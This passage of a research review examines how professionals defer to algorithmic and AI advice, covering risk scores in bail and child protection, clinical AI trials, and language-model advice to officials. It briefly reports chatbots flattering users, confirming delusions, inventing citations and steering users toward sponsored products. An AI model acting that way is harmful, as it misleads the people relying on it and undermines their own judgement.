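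The teams did not have to look at the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it. Children in households whose scores the teams could see later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index combining six hospital measures linked to abuse and neglect showed a small improvement of 0.05 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant. Grimon and Mills had registered the six measures in advance, but not the index. The share of children in the worst 1 per cent on the index fell by about 60 per cent, but they had not registered this outcome either.

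The teams achieved this without investigating more families or more of the children with high scores. They shifted investigations towards the children who, judging by later hospital records, were in danger. The score summarised a family's past contact with the agency but did not account for the new report. Notes from the meetings suggest that, with the history already summarised, the teams talked more about who lived in the home and what had changed. A family with a long record could get a high score but no visit if the new complaint was trivial. The law required an investigation of any clear allegation of sexual abuse, whatever the score.

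In this trial, the score seems to have changed what workers paid attention to, which sometimes led them to decide against the score. Counting how often decisions matched the scores would therefore have missed most of the tool's influence. The workers still had real authority and showed little sign of deferring to the tool.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a more direct effect in a trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, while little changed for the rest. The agency later received fewer new reports of maltreatment. Part of that drop may be due to the placements, since a child who has left home is less likely to be reported as maltreated there again. Like Grimon and Mills, Baron and colleagues found no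 evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

### Old habits and better information

In Oberman's model, an adviser builds up reliance over time. In Kentucky and Virginia, judges instead used risk scores less as the novelty passed. Unlike Oberman's adviser, a risk score does nothing to encourage reliance. Judges' own experience may also make them trust it less. They are likely to hear about a released defendant who commits a serious crime, but they never hear about a jailed one who would have stayed out of trouble, so the mistaken recommendations they see are the lenient ones.

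The influence of risk scores doesn't always fade. The mid-Atlantic city began giving its judges scores in the mid-2000s, and more than ten years later a change in the recommendation still moved the release rate by 14 points. Judges there usually decide before the hearing, with the report as their main source of information, and the hearing typically lasts less than five minutes. Judges may be less likely to stop following a recommendation when it is printed on a page they have to read anyway. The child-protection trials lasted 14 and 17 months, which may be too short to show whether their effects will fade. Trials may also exaggerate everyday compliance if participants believe, like the judge who felt obliged to defer, that the researchers need them to follow the tool.

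Overrides have helped most where officials had relevant information that the tool lacked. Screeners in Pennsylvania and Colorado had a fresh allegation in front of them, and the Colorado score was designed to exclude it. Most of the bail judges also had information that the algorithm lacked, but they used it badly. The Colorado teams had the further advantage of discussing each case until everyone agreed, which let colleagues challenge a worker who fixated on an irrelevant detail. The studies differ in too many ways to show which of these conditions mattered most.

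This difference matters for agencies tempted to make their scores binding. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating release decisions would substantially reduce misconduct in the city they studied, but would also discard the judgement of the few judges who outperformed the algorithm. Grimon and Mills used their Colorado data to estimate what would have happened if workers had been required to investigate every child above a certain score. They concluded that the workers probably did better when free to disregard the score.

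## Clinicians working with AI advice

In medicine, unlike in bail decisions, researchers can often use later tests or a panel of specialists to establish the right answer, or something close to it. They can then count how often doctors follow wrong advice and how often doctors reject correct advice. Researchers have found both errors, sometimes in the same experiment.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

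In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each mammogram came with a grade that they believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
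|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the wrongly labelled scans. The gaps between the columns overstate the harm from wrong advice because they compare it with right advice instead of no advice. The system was simulated, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions against applying the figures directly to a clinic.

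In the pilot study *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), fifty general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions, saw the output of a fictitious AI system and diagnosed them again. In everyday cases, correct advice raised the share of correct diagnoses from 73.6 to 86.8 per cent. In a separate set of cases, wrong advice lowered it by 24 percentage points, yet the doctors became slightly more confident. If both effects held for all cases, a system that was right 90 per cent of the time would add between nine and ten correct diagnoses per hundred, and one that was right less than about 65 per cent of the time would reduce the number of correct diagnoses.

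Wrong advice can also change where doctors look, which can leave them without the evidence they need to reject it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment that tracked radiologists' eyes. When the AI missed a cancer, the share of cancers that the median radiologist found fell from 71 to 39 per cent, and radiologists looked at the cancers less often and more briefly. The students in the simulated cockpit similarly missed events that the computer had not announced.

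### Meeting the AI halfway

Advice can do damage even if nobody adopts it outright. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. Half the images had a time limit. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

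In their final estimates, the experts gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own first estimate. This is anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to shift towards a number they have seen. It made the experts more accurate on average, but small shifts matter near a threshold. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells. Suppose the true figure is 20 per cent, the pathologist's first estimate is also 20, and the AI's is 34. If the pathologist averages the two estimates, the result is 27, and the laboratory runs a test that may miss a mutation.

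In about 7 per cent of all estimates made with AI, an expert moved from the right side of the 25 per cent line to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. That figure counts images where the AI was right, so the rate must have been higher when the AI's estimate was on the wrong side. But people who judge the same image twice will sometimes cross the line by chance, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often that happens.

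Time pressure made the errors resulting from these reversals larger and increased the experts' reliance on the AI, but it did not make the reversals more frequent. Experts with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less.

### A false label and 60 patients

A doctor who starts out trusting an AI system might still correct it by watching what happens to patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with doctors recruited online. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time, all with an invented disease, and chose whether to give each a new drug. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After each choice, the doctor learned whether the patient had recovered.

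The classification was meaningless, because patients with either label recovered at the same rates. In the first experiment the drug worked equally well for everyone, and in the second it had no effect.

| | Effective drug (105 doctors) | Useless drug (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
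| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Doctors' rating of the drug for "highly sensitive" patients, out of 100 | 70 | 68 |
| Doctors' rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

Only the label distinguished one patient from another, so the gaps in treatment (more than 30 points in the first experiment and more than 40 in the second) directly measure the label's influence.

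Doctors who followed the label also saw less of the evidence against it. In the second experiment, doctors left an average of only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had few chances to see that people recovered just as often without the drug. But this can't be the whole explanation, because doctors also rated the drug as moderately effective for the 30 "less sensitive" patients. On average, they treated about 11 of these and left 19 untreated, and a similar share of each group would have recovered (roughly eight of the 11 and 13 of the 19).

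Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that some of this deference may have been reasonable. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, their training encourages them to follow established classifications, and they could assume that somebody had validated this one. These are good reasons to start by treating patients according to the label, but weaker reasons to still believe in a useless drug after 60 patients. Doctors' general attitudes to AI had no detectable effect on how they used the labels, so hiring sceptics might not reduce deference.

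### Faulty answers from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

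Doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss in those cases was probably about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors with flawed advice would have done better alone. It also can't show whether the course helped, because all the doctors had taken it.

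Medical students seem to have the same difficulty. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, found that students gained most from AI when their own diagnoses were weakest, but did not reliably tell helpful from harmful influence. Both studies used prepared cases, whereas in a real consultation the doctor is still gathering facts when the advice arrives. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from 2026, tested spoken suggestions during simulated consultations and also reported a sign of over-reliance.

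### Good advice that doctors failed to use

An American trial had found nearly the opposite problem a year earlier. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether access to GPT-4, a language model, improved doctors' diagnoses. The 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, as *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts, so the doctors who had access would have done far better by copying its answers.

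GPT-4 is now an old model, and the harm from ignoring good advice has probably grown since. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) describes a Harvard-led study in which OpenAI's later o1-preview matched or outperformed well-trained doctors at emergency triage and managing cases.

The best explanation of how doctors waste good advice comes from an experiment with chest X-rays. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability that each patient had various conditions. Sometimes the radiologists had only the X-ray, and sometimes they also had the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history or both. The researchers judged accuracy by agreement with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists, since many of these conditions have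 no definitive test.

The AI, which used only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions brought the radiologists' estimates about 18 per cent closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Clinical history improved their accuracy by about 4 per cent, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Radiologists did better with the AI's prediction when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when it was uncertain. Radiologists who had been unsure also did better with the prediction, while those who had been confident that nothing was wrong did worse.

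To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own opinion. The calculation uses odds, so a 20 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Leaving out random variation, their best-fitting model is

log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(own odds) + 0.26 × log(strength of the AI's evidence),

where the strength of the evidence is the factor by which the AI's prediction multiplies the odds for an average patient. If the AI and the radiologist had independent evidence, both weights should be 1. Radiologists therefore gave the AI far too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect.

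Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a condition, and a radiologist estimates from an X-ray that one patient's chance of having it is 20 per cent. The AI's estimate is 1 per cent. If the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's, the correct combined estimate would be about 2 per cent. The formula gives 14 per cent, which means the radiologist moves in the right direction but disregards most of the advice.

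Now suppose the AI's estimate is 40 per cent. That is well above the 10 per cent for an average patient, so the formula raises the radiologist's estimate from 20 to 32 per cent. But both estimates come from the same X-ray. If both are based on the same faint shadow, the formula has counted that evidence twice, and the radiologist should have stayed at 20 per cent.

The radiologists also made this second mistake, treating the AI's prediction as if it were independent of what they had already seen. When the AI's predicted probability of a condition was between 20 and 60 per cent, they raised their estimates on average, whereas correctly combining the prediction with their own assessments would have lowered them. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain this on its own, because their estimates would still have moved in the right direction, just not far enough.

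Only 16 per cent of the radiologists thought the system inaccurate, so hostility to AI doesn't explain the result either. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

These experiments all measure how doctors use advice while they have it. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can flag suspicious spots on the video. Randomised trials have found that the software raises the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. However, *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026) cites a 39 per cent increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, much of it probably unnecessary. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026) notes that later studies of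 everyday practice have questioned how much the software helps.

Four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopies in late 2021. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 endoscopists performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced the software. The study period was September 2021 to March 2022, according to Reiss in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. The share of patients with a detected adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, HMP Global Learning Network reports. The true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

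A before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes at the centres over the same months. The study adjusted for patients' age and sex, but it included only 19 doctors and had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and speculated that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible.

Even if AI caused the fall in detection rates, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. The study's conclusion refers to an effect on their "behaviour". They may have got used to waiting for the AI to flag something and scanned the screen less actively, in which case they could perhaps recover the old habit within weeks. If they could no longer recognise a flat adenoma, they would need retraining. Six months of detection rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

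Other evidence suggests that AI advice may not erode doctors' skills. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls their findings "a reassuring signal". Software that repeatedly points out adenomas might well teach some doctors to spot them. For now, concern about lost skill is more widespread than evidence of it. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) reports a survey in which 77 per cent of American doctors and 70 per cent of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

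Some doctors think the loss would not matter much. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive quoted by Tanner, once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says they no longer need to, because the technology can handle many of those complications. The comparison applies less well to AI advice, because keyhole surgeons still judge for themselves what they see. An endoscopist who finds fewer adenomas unaided has less to fall back on if the software fails, like Oberman's driver, who could no longer work out the route alone.

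### Deferring too much and too little

Professionals can give AI advice too much weight or too little. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave it too little weight when the AI was confident and too much when it was uncertain, on the same kind of X-ray and often on the same day. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in ten of them, but also found doctors who dismissed alerts or stopped trusting a system after seeing it make mistakes.

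The way a system presents its advice may explain some of the difference. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists saw one definite grade per scan and mostly followed it, having first seen ten correct grades in a row. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues saw percentages and mostly held to their own view. But the tasks and the accuracy of the advice also differed, and neither experiment varied only the presentation.

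It is also hard to say which doctors use AI well. Experienced radiologists and pathologists relied on it less, which makes them less likely to follow its mistakes but also less likely to benefit when it is right. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 48 per cent of radiologists became more accurate with the AI, and neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones would improve. A hospital therefore can't solve the problem just by giving the tool to its senior staff.

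Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own readings properly, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. One of them, Pranav Rajpurkar, made a similar case for separate roles in a 2025 editorial with the cardiologist Eric Topol. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence", he said in RSNA's press release (2025). Under such a division, the AI would openly decide the cases assigned to it rather than advise on them, and the hospital would have to answer for choosing those cases.

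## Language-model advice to officials, executives and professionals

Software that reads X-rays answers a fixed question, and the hospital keeps both the software's answer and the doctor's report. A minister who asks a chatbot whether to close a railway line writes the question herself, chooses how much background to include, and can ask again in different words if she dislikes the answer. The company that runs the chatbot has the conversation but seldom learns what she decided, and the ministry usually has no copy of the conversation, so no log shows whether she overrode the advice.

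Researchers therefore have to work from partial records. Conversation logs are the best of these because they record what people typed, rather than what people remember or are willing to admit.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. The team, which included David Duvenaud, a co-author of the essay on gradual disempowerment, looked for small-scale disempowerment in single conversations. They defined people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about a situation are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

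One example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her to put jobs above wildlife even though she cares more about wildlife. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates her view, and she might send it because she is short of time.

Sharma and colleagues couldn't read people's values from a log, so they mostly counted conversations with the potential for such a loss. Language models rated each conversation from "none" to "severe". The most common severe problem, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. Severe cases of people handing over moral judgements or decisions were rarer, though each type occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Signs that someone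 had actually acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 per cent of conversations. Typically, the person had sent a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it.

Even a few mistaken ratings can distort rates this low. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but it could still have rated some moderate cases as severe. If it wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for 0.05 percentage points of the 0.076 per cent rate. The count of people who acted against their values is more likely to be too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

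The overall rates are also low because about 40 per cent of the conversations were about software, and fewer than 1 per cent of those had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. The rate was about 8 per cent for relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent for health, and about 5 per cent for society and culture.

None of these figures measures deference. Sharma and colleagues say that deference need not be disempowering, since people may rightly choose to follow an adviser. A manager who lets Claude choose between two candidates for a job, and is happy with the result, would at most count as a potential case of disempowerment. They looked most closely at this kind of behaviour in 13,172 conversations where people handed over value-laden decisions or actions to a moderate or severe degree. Most often, Claude supplied a complete script, such as a ready-to-send message, and users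 seemed to accept it with little change. Personal relationships were the most common subject, followed by careers.

In a separate set of over 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This fits the assumption in Oberman's model that people who rely on an adviser rate it more highly, although users who rate conversations may not be typical. Conversations in which users had acted against their values scored well below average, partly because the researchers identified them by looking for expressions of regret. Users who had adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

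The share of rated conversations with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This may be partly because better models gave people fewer ordinary failures to complain about, so troubling conversations made up a larger share of those rated.

### How often people ask what to do

Estimates of how much chatbot use involves seeking advice range from about 1 per cent of conversations to half of all messages, depending on what counts as advice. Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, found 16,447 requests for help with a decision about the user's own situation among about 1.8 million opening messages in public chat collections, or 0.9 per cent. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined one whole conversation from each of roughly 639,000 users and found that 6 per cent asked what they should do in their personal lives. A 2025 study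 by Chatterji and colleagues, cited by Baek and colleagues, classified about half of consumer messages as "asking", a much broader category.

Anthropic's 6 per cent would not include an official's question about which of three tenders to accept, because the question is not about her personal life. So even the best logs provide little evidence about advice on public decisions.

Two studies show how much a model's answer can depend on what the user writes. Baek and colleagues found that about one in six requests in their largest collection was long but contained little usable information. A manager might, for example, describe a quarrelsome department in three paragraphs and end with "any thoughts?". Models gave such requests shorter and vaguer answers, and did not ask for the missing facts. Anthropic found flattery, or sycophancy, in 9 per cent of its guidance conversations. The rate was also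 9 per cent when users didn't push back against what Claude had told them, but 18 per cent when they did.

People may also check less when an answer looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations from January 2026, about an eighth of which produced a document, a piece of code or something similar. In that eighth, people gave more detailed instructions than in the other conversations, but the share who checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower and the share who pointed out missing context was 5.2 points lower. They may have checked outside the conversation, for example by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague.

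Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. Finding out takes an experiment. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot far more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

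People can apparently admire an adviser without acting differently, but the experiment's 572 participants were too few to rule out a real effect. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1 when people talk to the chatbot instead of deciding alone.

### What executives, officials and judges report

Surveys reach people whose conversations researchers can't read. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds used AI regularly, but average use was only an hour and a half a week, and a quarter did not use it at all. Such light use makes it unlikely that executives let AI make all their decisions, at least for now, although an executive can settle a large decision in a ten-minute conversation.

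Three older surveys, including the best-known ones of public servants and courts, will understate use today. For *Generative AI is already widespread in the public sector* (2024), Bright, Enock and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, surveyed 938 British public-service professionals. They found that 22 per cent used generative AI at work and 45 per cent knew of its use in their area. In late 2023, UNESCO surveyed 563 judges, prosecutors, lawyers and other court staff in 96 countries. It found that 44 per cent had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9 per cent said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training. The American Bar Association put lawyers' use of AI at 30 per cent in 2024, up from 11 per cent a year earlier.

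"Use" covers everything from correcting punctuation to choosing a verdict, so these percentages set only a loose upper limit on deference. People may also not disclose their use. The gap between 22 and 45 per cent in the British survey could mean that several people know the same user, or that some respondents were more willing to report a colleague's use than their own. People also can't report an influence they haven't noticed, as with the book buyers whom a chatbot steered toward sponsored titles.

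In an experiment by Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), more than 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead, then either discussed it with colleagues or consulted ChatGPT, and forecast again. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts were worse than those of the executives who had talked to each other. A survey would miss this effect, because both groups could truthfully have said that they sought a second opinion and then made up their own minds.

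### Presidents and prime ministers

In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He said he asked what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. Critics objected that voters had not elected a chatbot. But asking for the opposite case is one of the safer ways to use a system that tends to agree with its user, as long as the user seriously considers the answer, and only Kristersson knows whether he did.

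In October 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, publicly used a chatbot's answers to defend a decision (Yi, 2026, *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*). Lee had invited the heads of two investigative agencies to Cabinet meetings. Opponents argued that this threatened the agencies' independence, since they might have to investigate the government. Lee replied on X under the heading "I asked Gemini", with answers from Google's chatbot according to which keeping the agency heads out would contradict the law that places them under the president's authority.

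Opposition politicians then put questions to Gemini. One reported getting a warning that attendance could make the agencies look less independent, and another reported an answer that regular attendance was inappropriate. A third accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". Both sides may have quoted Gemini accurately, since the president can have legal authority over an agency even if using that authority would damage public confidence.

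Lee's office denied that he was relying on AI to govern. According to Park Ji-won's 2026 report in the South Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo*, the office said he had publicly made the same argument at a Cabinet meeting on 13 October, eight days before the post. If so, the chatbot's answer matched a view he already held and did not influence his decision. He used the answer to persuade other people, much as Kentucky's judges may have used an official recommendation as cover for leniency. Researchers who search public statements for signs of reliance will find many cases like this, because politicians have more reason to quote chatbot answers that support their views than to admit that a chatbot's answer changed their mind.

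American politicians offer fewer details. Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, reports that President Trump told journalists in September that he uses AI but did not want to say how. Senator Tommy Tuberville has said he consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about subjects such as Medicare. Tuberville's admission deserves more attention than Lee's post, because a senator learning about a subject from a chatbot has less to check its answers against than a president who already holds a firm view.

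The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* that AI may amplify leaders' biases by "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". The Korean dispute fits that description well. The danger differs from steering because the adviser has no aim of its own and the leader still controls the conclusion, but the leader loses the chance to find out that the conclusion is wrong. An official who privately doubts the president's plan might say so, whereas a chatbot given only the president's description of the plan may have no basis for questioning it.

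How much an AI's advice influences a leader depends on who else the leader listens to. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, argues that there is no simple way to monitor whether someone uses AI well, and that powerful people need a network that holds them to account. She also points out that a chatbot's answer may not have come from the sources it lists, although a reader can still check whether they support it.

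### Drafting rules and staff papers

The officials who draft regulations may have more influence on the details than anyone above them, and some are starting to have a language model write the first draft. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes reported plans at the US Department of Transportation to have Google's Gemini write proposed rules, and a Treasury tool that can identify regulations to repeal and draft the documents. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* describes a more modest use at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which uses AI to analyse public comments.

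The Transportation plan goes furthest. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud*, drawing on ProPublica's reporting, concludes that officials want language models to take the lead while people monitor "AI-to-AI interactions". Some staff feared being reduced to proofreading. An official must still sign each rule, so officials would keep formal authority. But a first draft settles many questions that a reviewer may never think to reopen, such as which vehicles a safety rule covers and which exemptions it allows.

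Reviewing a draft properly also takes people. The department has 4,000 fewer employees than before the administration's cuts, including over 100 fewer lawyers, according to AutoConnectedCar's *USDOT Plans on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Write Regulations* (2026). In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the cuts make it harder for the boss to investigate just as the subordinate becomes able to produce more proposals. But the evidence so far covers only the department's plans. Nobody has published a comparison of the drafts with the final rules, which would show how much the reviewers changed.

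A cruder case from 2025 is better documented, because it came out in a lawsuit. According to GovExec's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, staff at the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, used ChatGPT to assess humanities grants. They asked it to state in fewer than 120 characters whether each grant fell under the diversity programmes that officials wanted to eliminate. Because the question was fixed and the answer had to be so short, the chatbot worked something like a risk score. Whoever wrote the question held most of the power, since officials had already decided what to do with a grant that matched it.

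In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT and security at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He was talking about AI agents that would do technical work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. This is delegation rather than advice, and the restrictions he wants are the kind that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. But his reason applies to advice too, because an office without enough staff to monitor its software probably also has too few to check the advice it gets from AI.

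Canter (2026) writes in *Automating the Action Officer* that Pentagon staff officers still prepare charts, papers and briefings much as their predecessors did in 1956. Canter, who has done the job, wants to automate much of it, but warns that going too far would weaken officers' critical thinking and break the chain of accountability.

Canter divides the work into receiving a task, assigning it, analysing it, producing a paper or briefing, and following through. Automating the assignment of tasks would shift little power. Automating the analysis would shift more, because the officer who does it decides how to frame the problem. A general who receives three courses of action can reject all three, but is unlikely to ask about a fourth that the analysis left out. If a model did the analysis, the general could override its recommendation every week and still choose only among the options it had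 supplied.

### Invented citations

Most unchecked advice leaves no sign that it went unchecked, but invented citations are an exception. Language models sometimes cite court cases or articles that do not exist, and anyone can discover this by looking them up. An invented citation in a finished document therefore shows, like the planted errors in laboratory experiments, that nobody who handled the document opened that source.

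The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions dealing with material fabricated by AI. By November 2025 it listed more than 500 cases worldwide, and it has kept growing. Lawyers submitted the material in many of these cases, and people representing themselves did so in many others. Judges have made the same mistake in their rulings. Two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings in July 2025 and later told the Senate that staff had used ChatGPT in one case and Perplexity, an AI search engine, in the other. Both said that the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

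Consultants have also submitted work with invented sources. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a A$440,000 report to the Australian government on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients. An academic had found that the report cited publications that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report and disclosed that it had used a language model. The department said that the recommendations had not changed, which would mean that they had not depended on the invented sources.

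These incidents can't show how common unchecked reliance is. The 500 cases are a tiny share of the millions of filings courts receive each year, but the database includes only fabrications that someone noticed and a court wrote about. It also misses more dangerous errors. When a model cites a real case but misstates what the court decided, anyone who checks only that the case exists will miss the error, and when it leaves out the best case for the other side, perhaps nobody will notice. If invented citations eventually become less common, the reason may be that models have stopped producing them, and lawyers could still be signing filings without checking them.

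### Many people, one adviser

A county's bail score affects only that county, whereas a few language models now advise ministers, their opponents, the lawyers who challenge the ministers' decisions and the judges who hear the cases. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the rates they found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that carry a severe risk of distorting someone's picture of reality.

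Sharing an adviser also weakens the protection against mistakes that comes from asking several people. Suppose three officials vote on a question, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. If all three follow the same answer from a model that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time too, and their agreement makes the mistake look more reliable than it is.

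When an answer is hard to get, Bryson tries several independent models, preferably from different countries and with different knowledge behind them. The benefit is limited because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. A colleague with first-hand knowledge of the subject may be more useful than another model.

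But people who share a model do not necessarily receive the same advice. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation with participants, it suggested donating £36.70 on average, close to the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. It had adapted to the people it was talking to, as Gemini may have done in South Korea. A shared model therefore probably makes decisions more uniform when users have no opinion and ask a plain question than when they arrive with a strong opinion. Most people are in the first situation on most subjects, as is a senator learning about Medicare.

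In every case, users share a supplier. After finding that Claude was often sycophantic about relationships, Anthropic created training examples to correct it, and the next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often in a test based on earlier conversations. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from those examples. The change was very likely for the better, but it altered the advice a very large number of people receive about their marriages, and few of them will have known. A supplier could shift advice on taxation or policing in the same way, by design or by accident. One speaker quoted by GovExec worried about officials using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, because critics say its answers follow Musk's opinions.

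Lazar's point about small effects on very many people applies to shifts of this kind. If the £4.60 gap between people who consulted ChatGPT and people who decided alone were real, a million lottery winners who consulted it would give £4.6 million less to charity, and each would feel that the decision was their own. To look for such a gap, researchers need enough people who still decide without the model, and they would find hardly any if nearly every office consulted the same few systems.

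## Case reports of people blamed for decisions a system shaped

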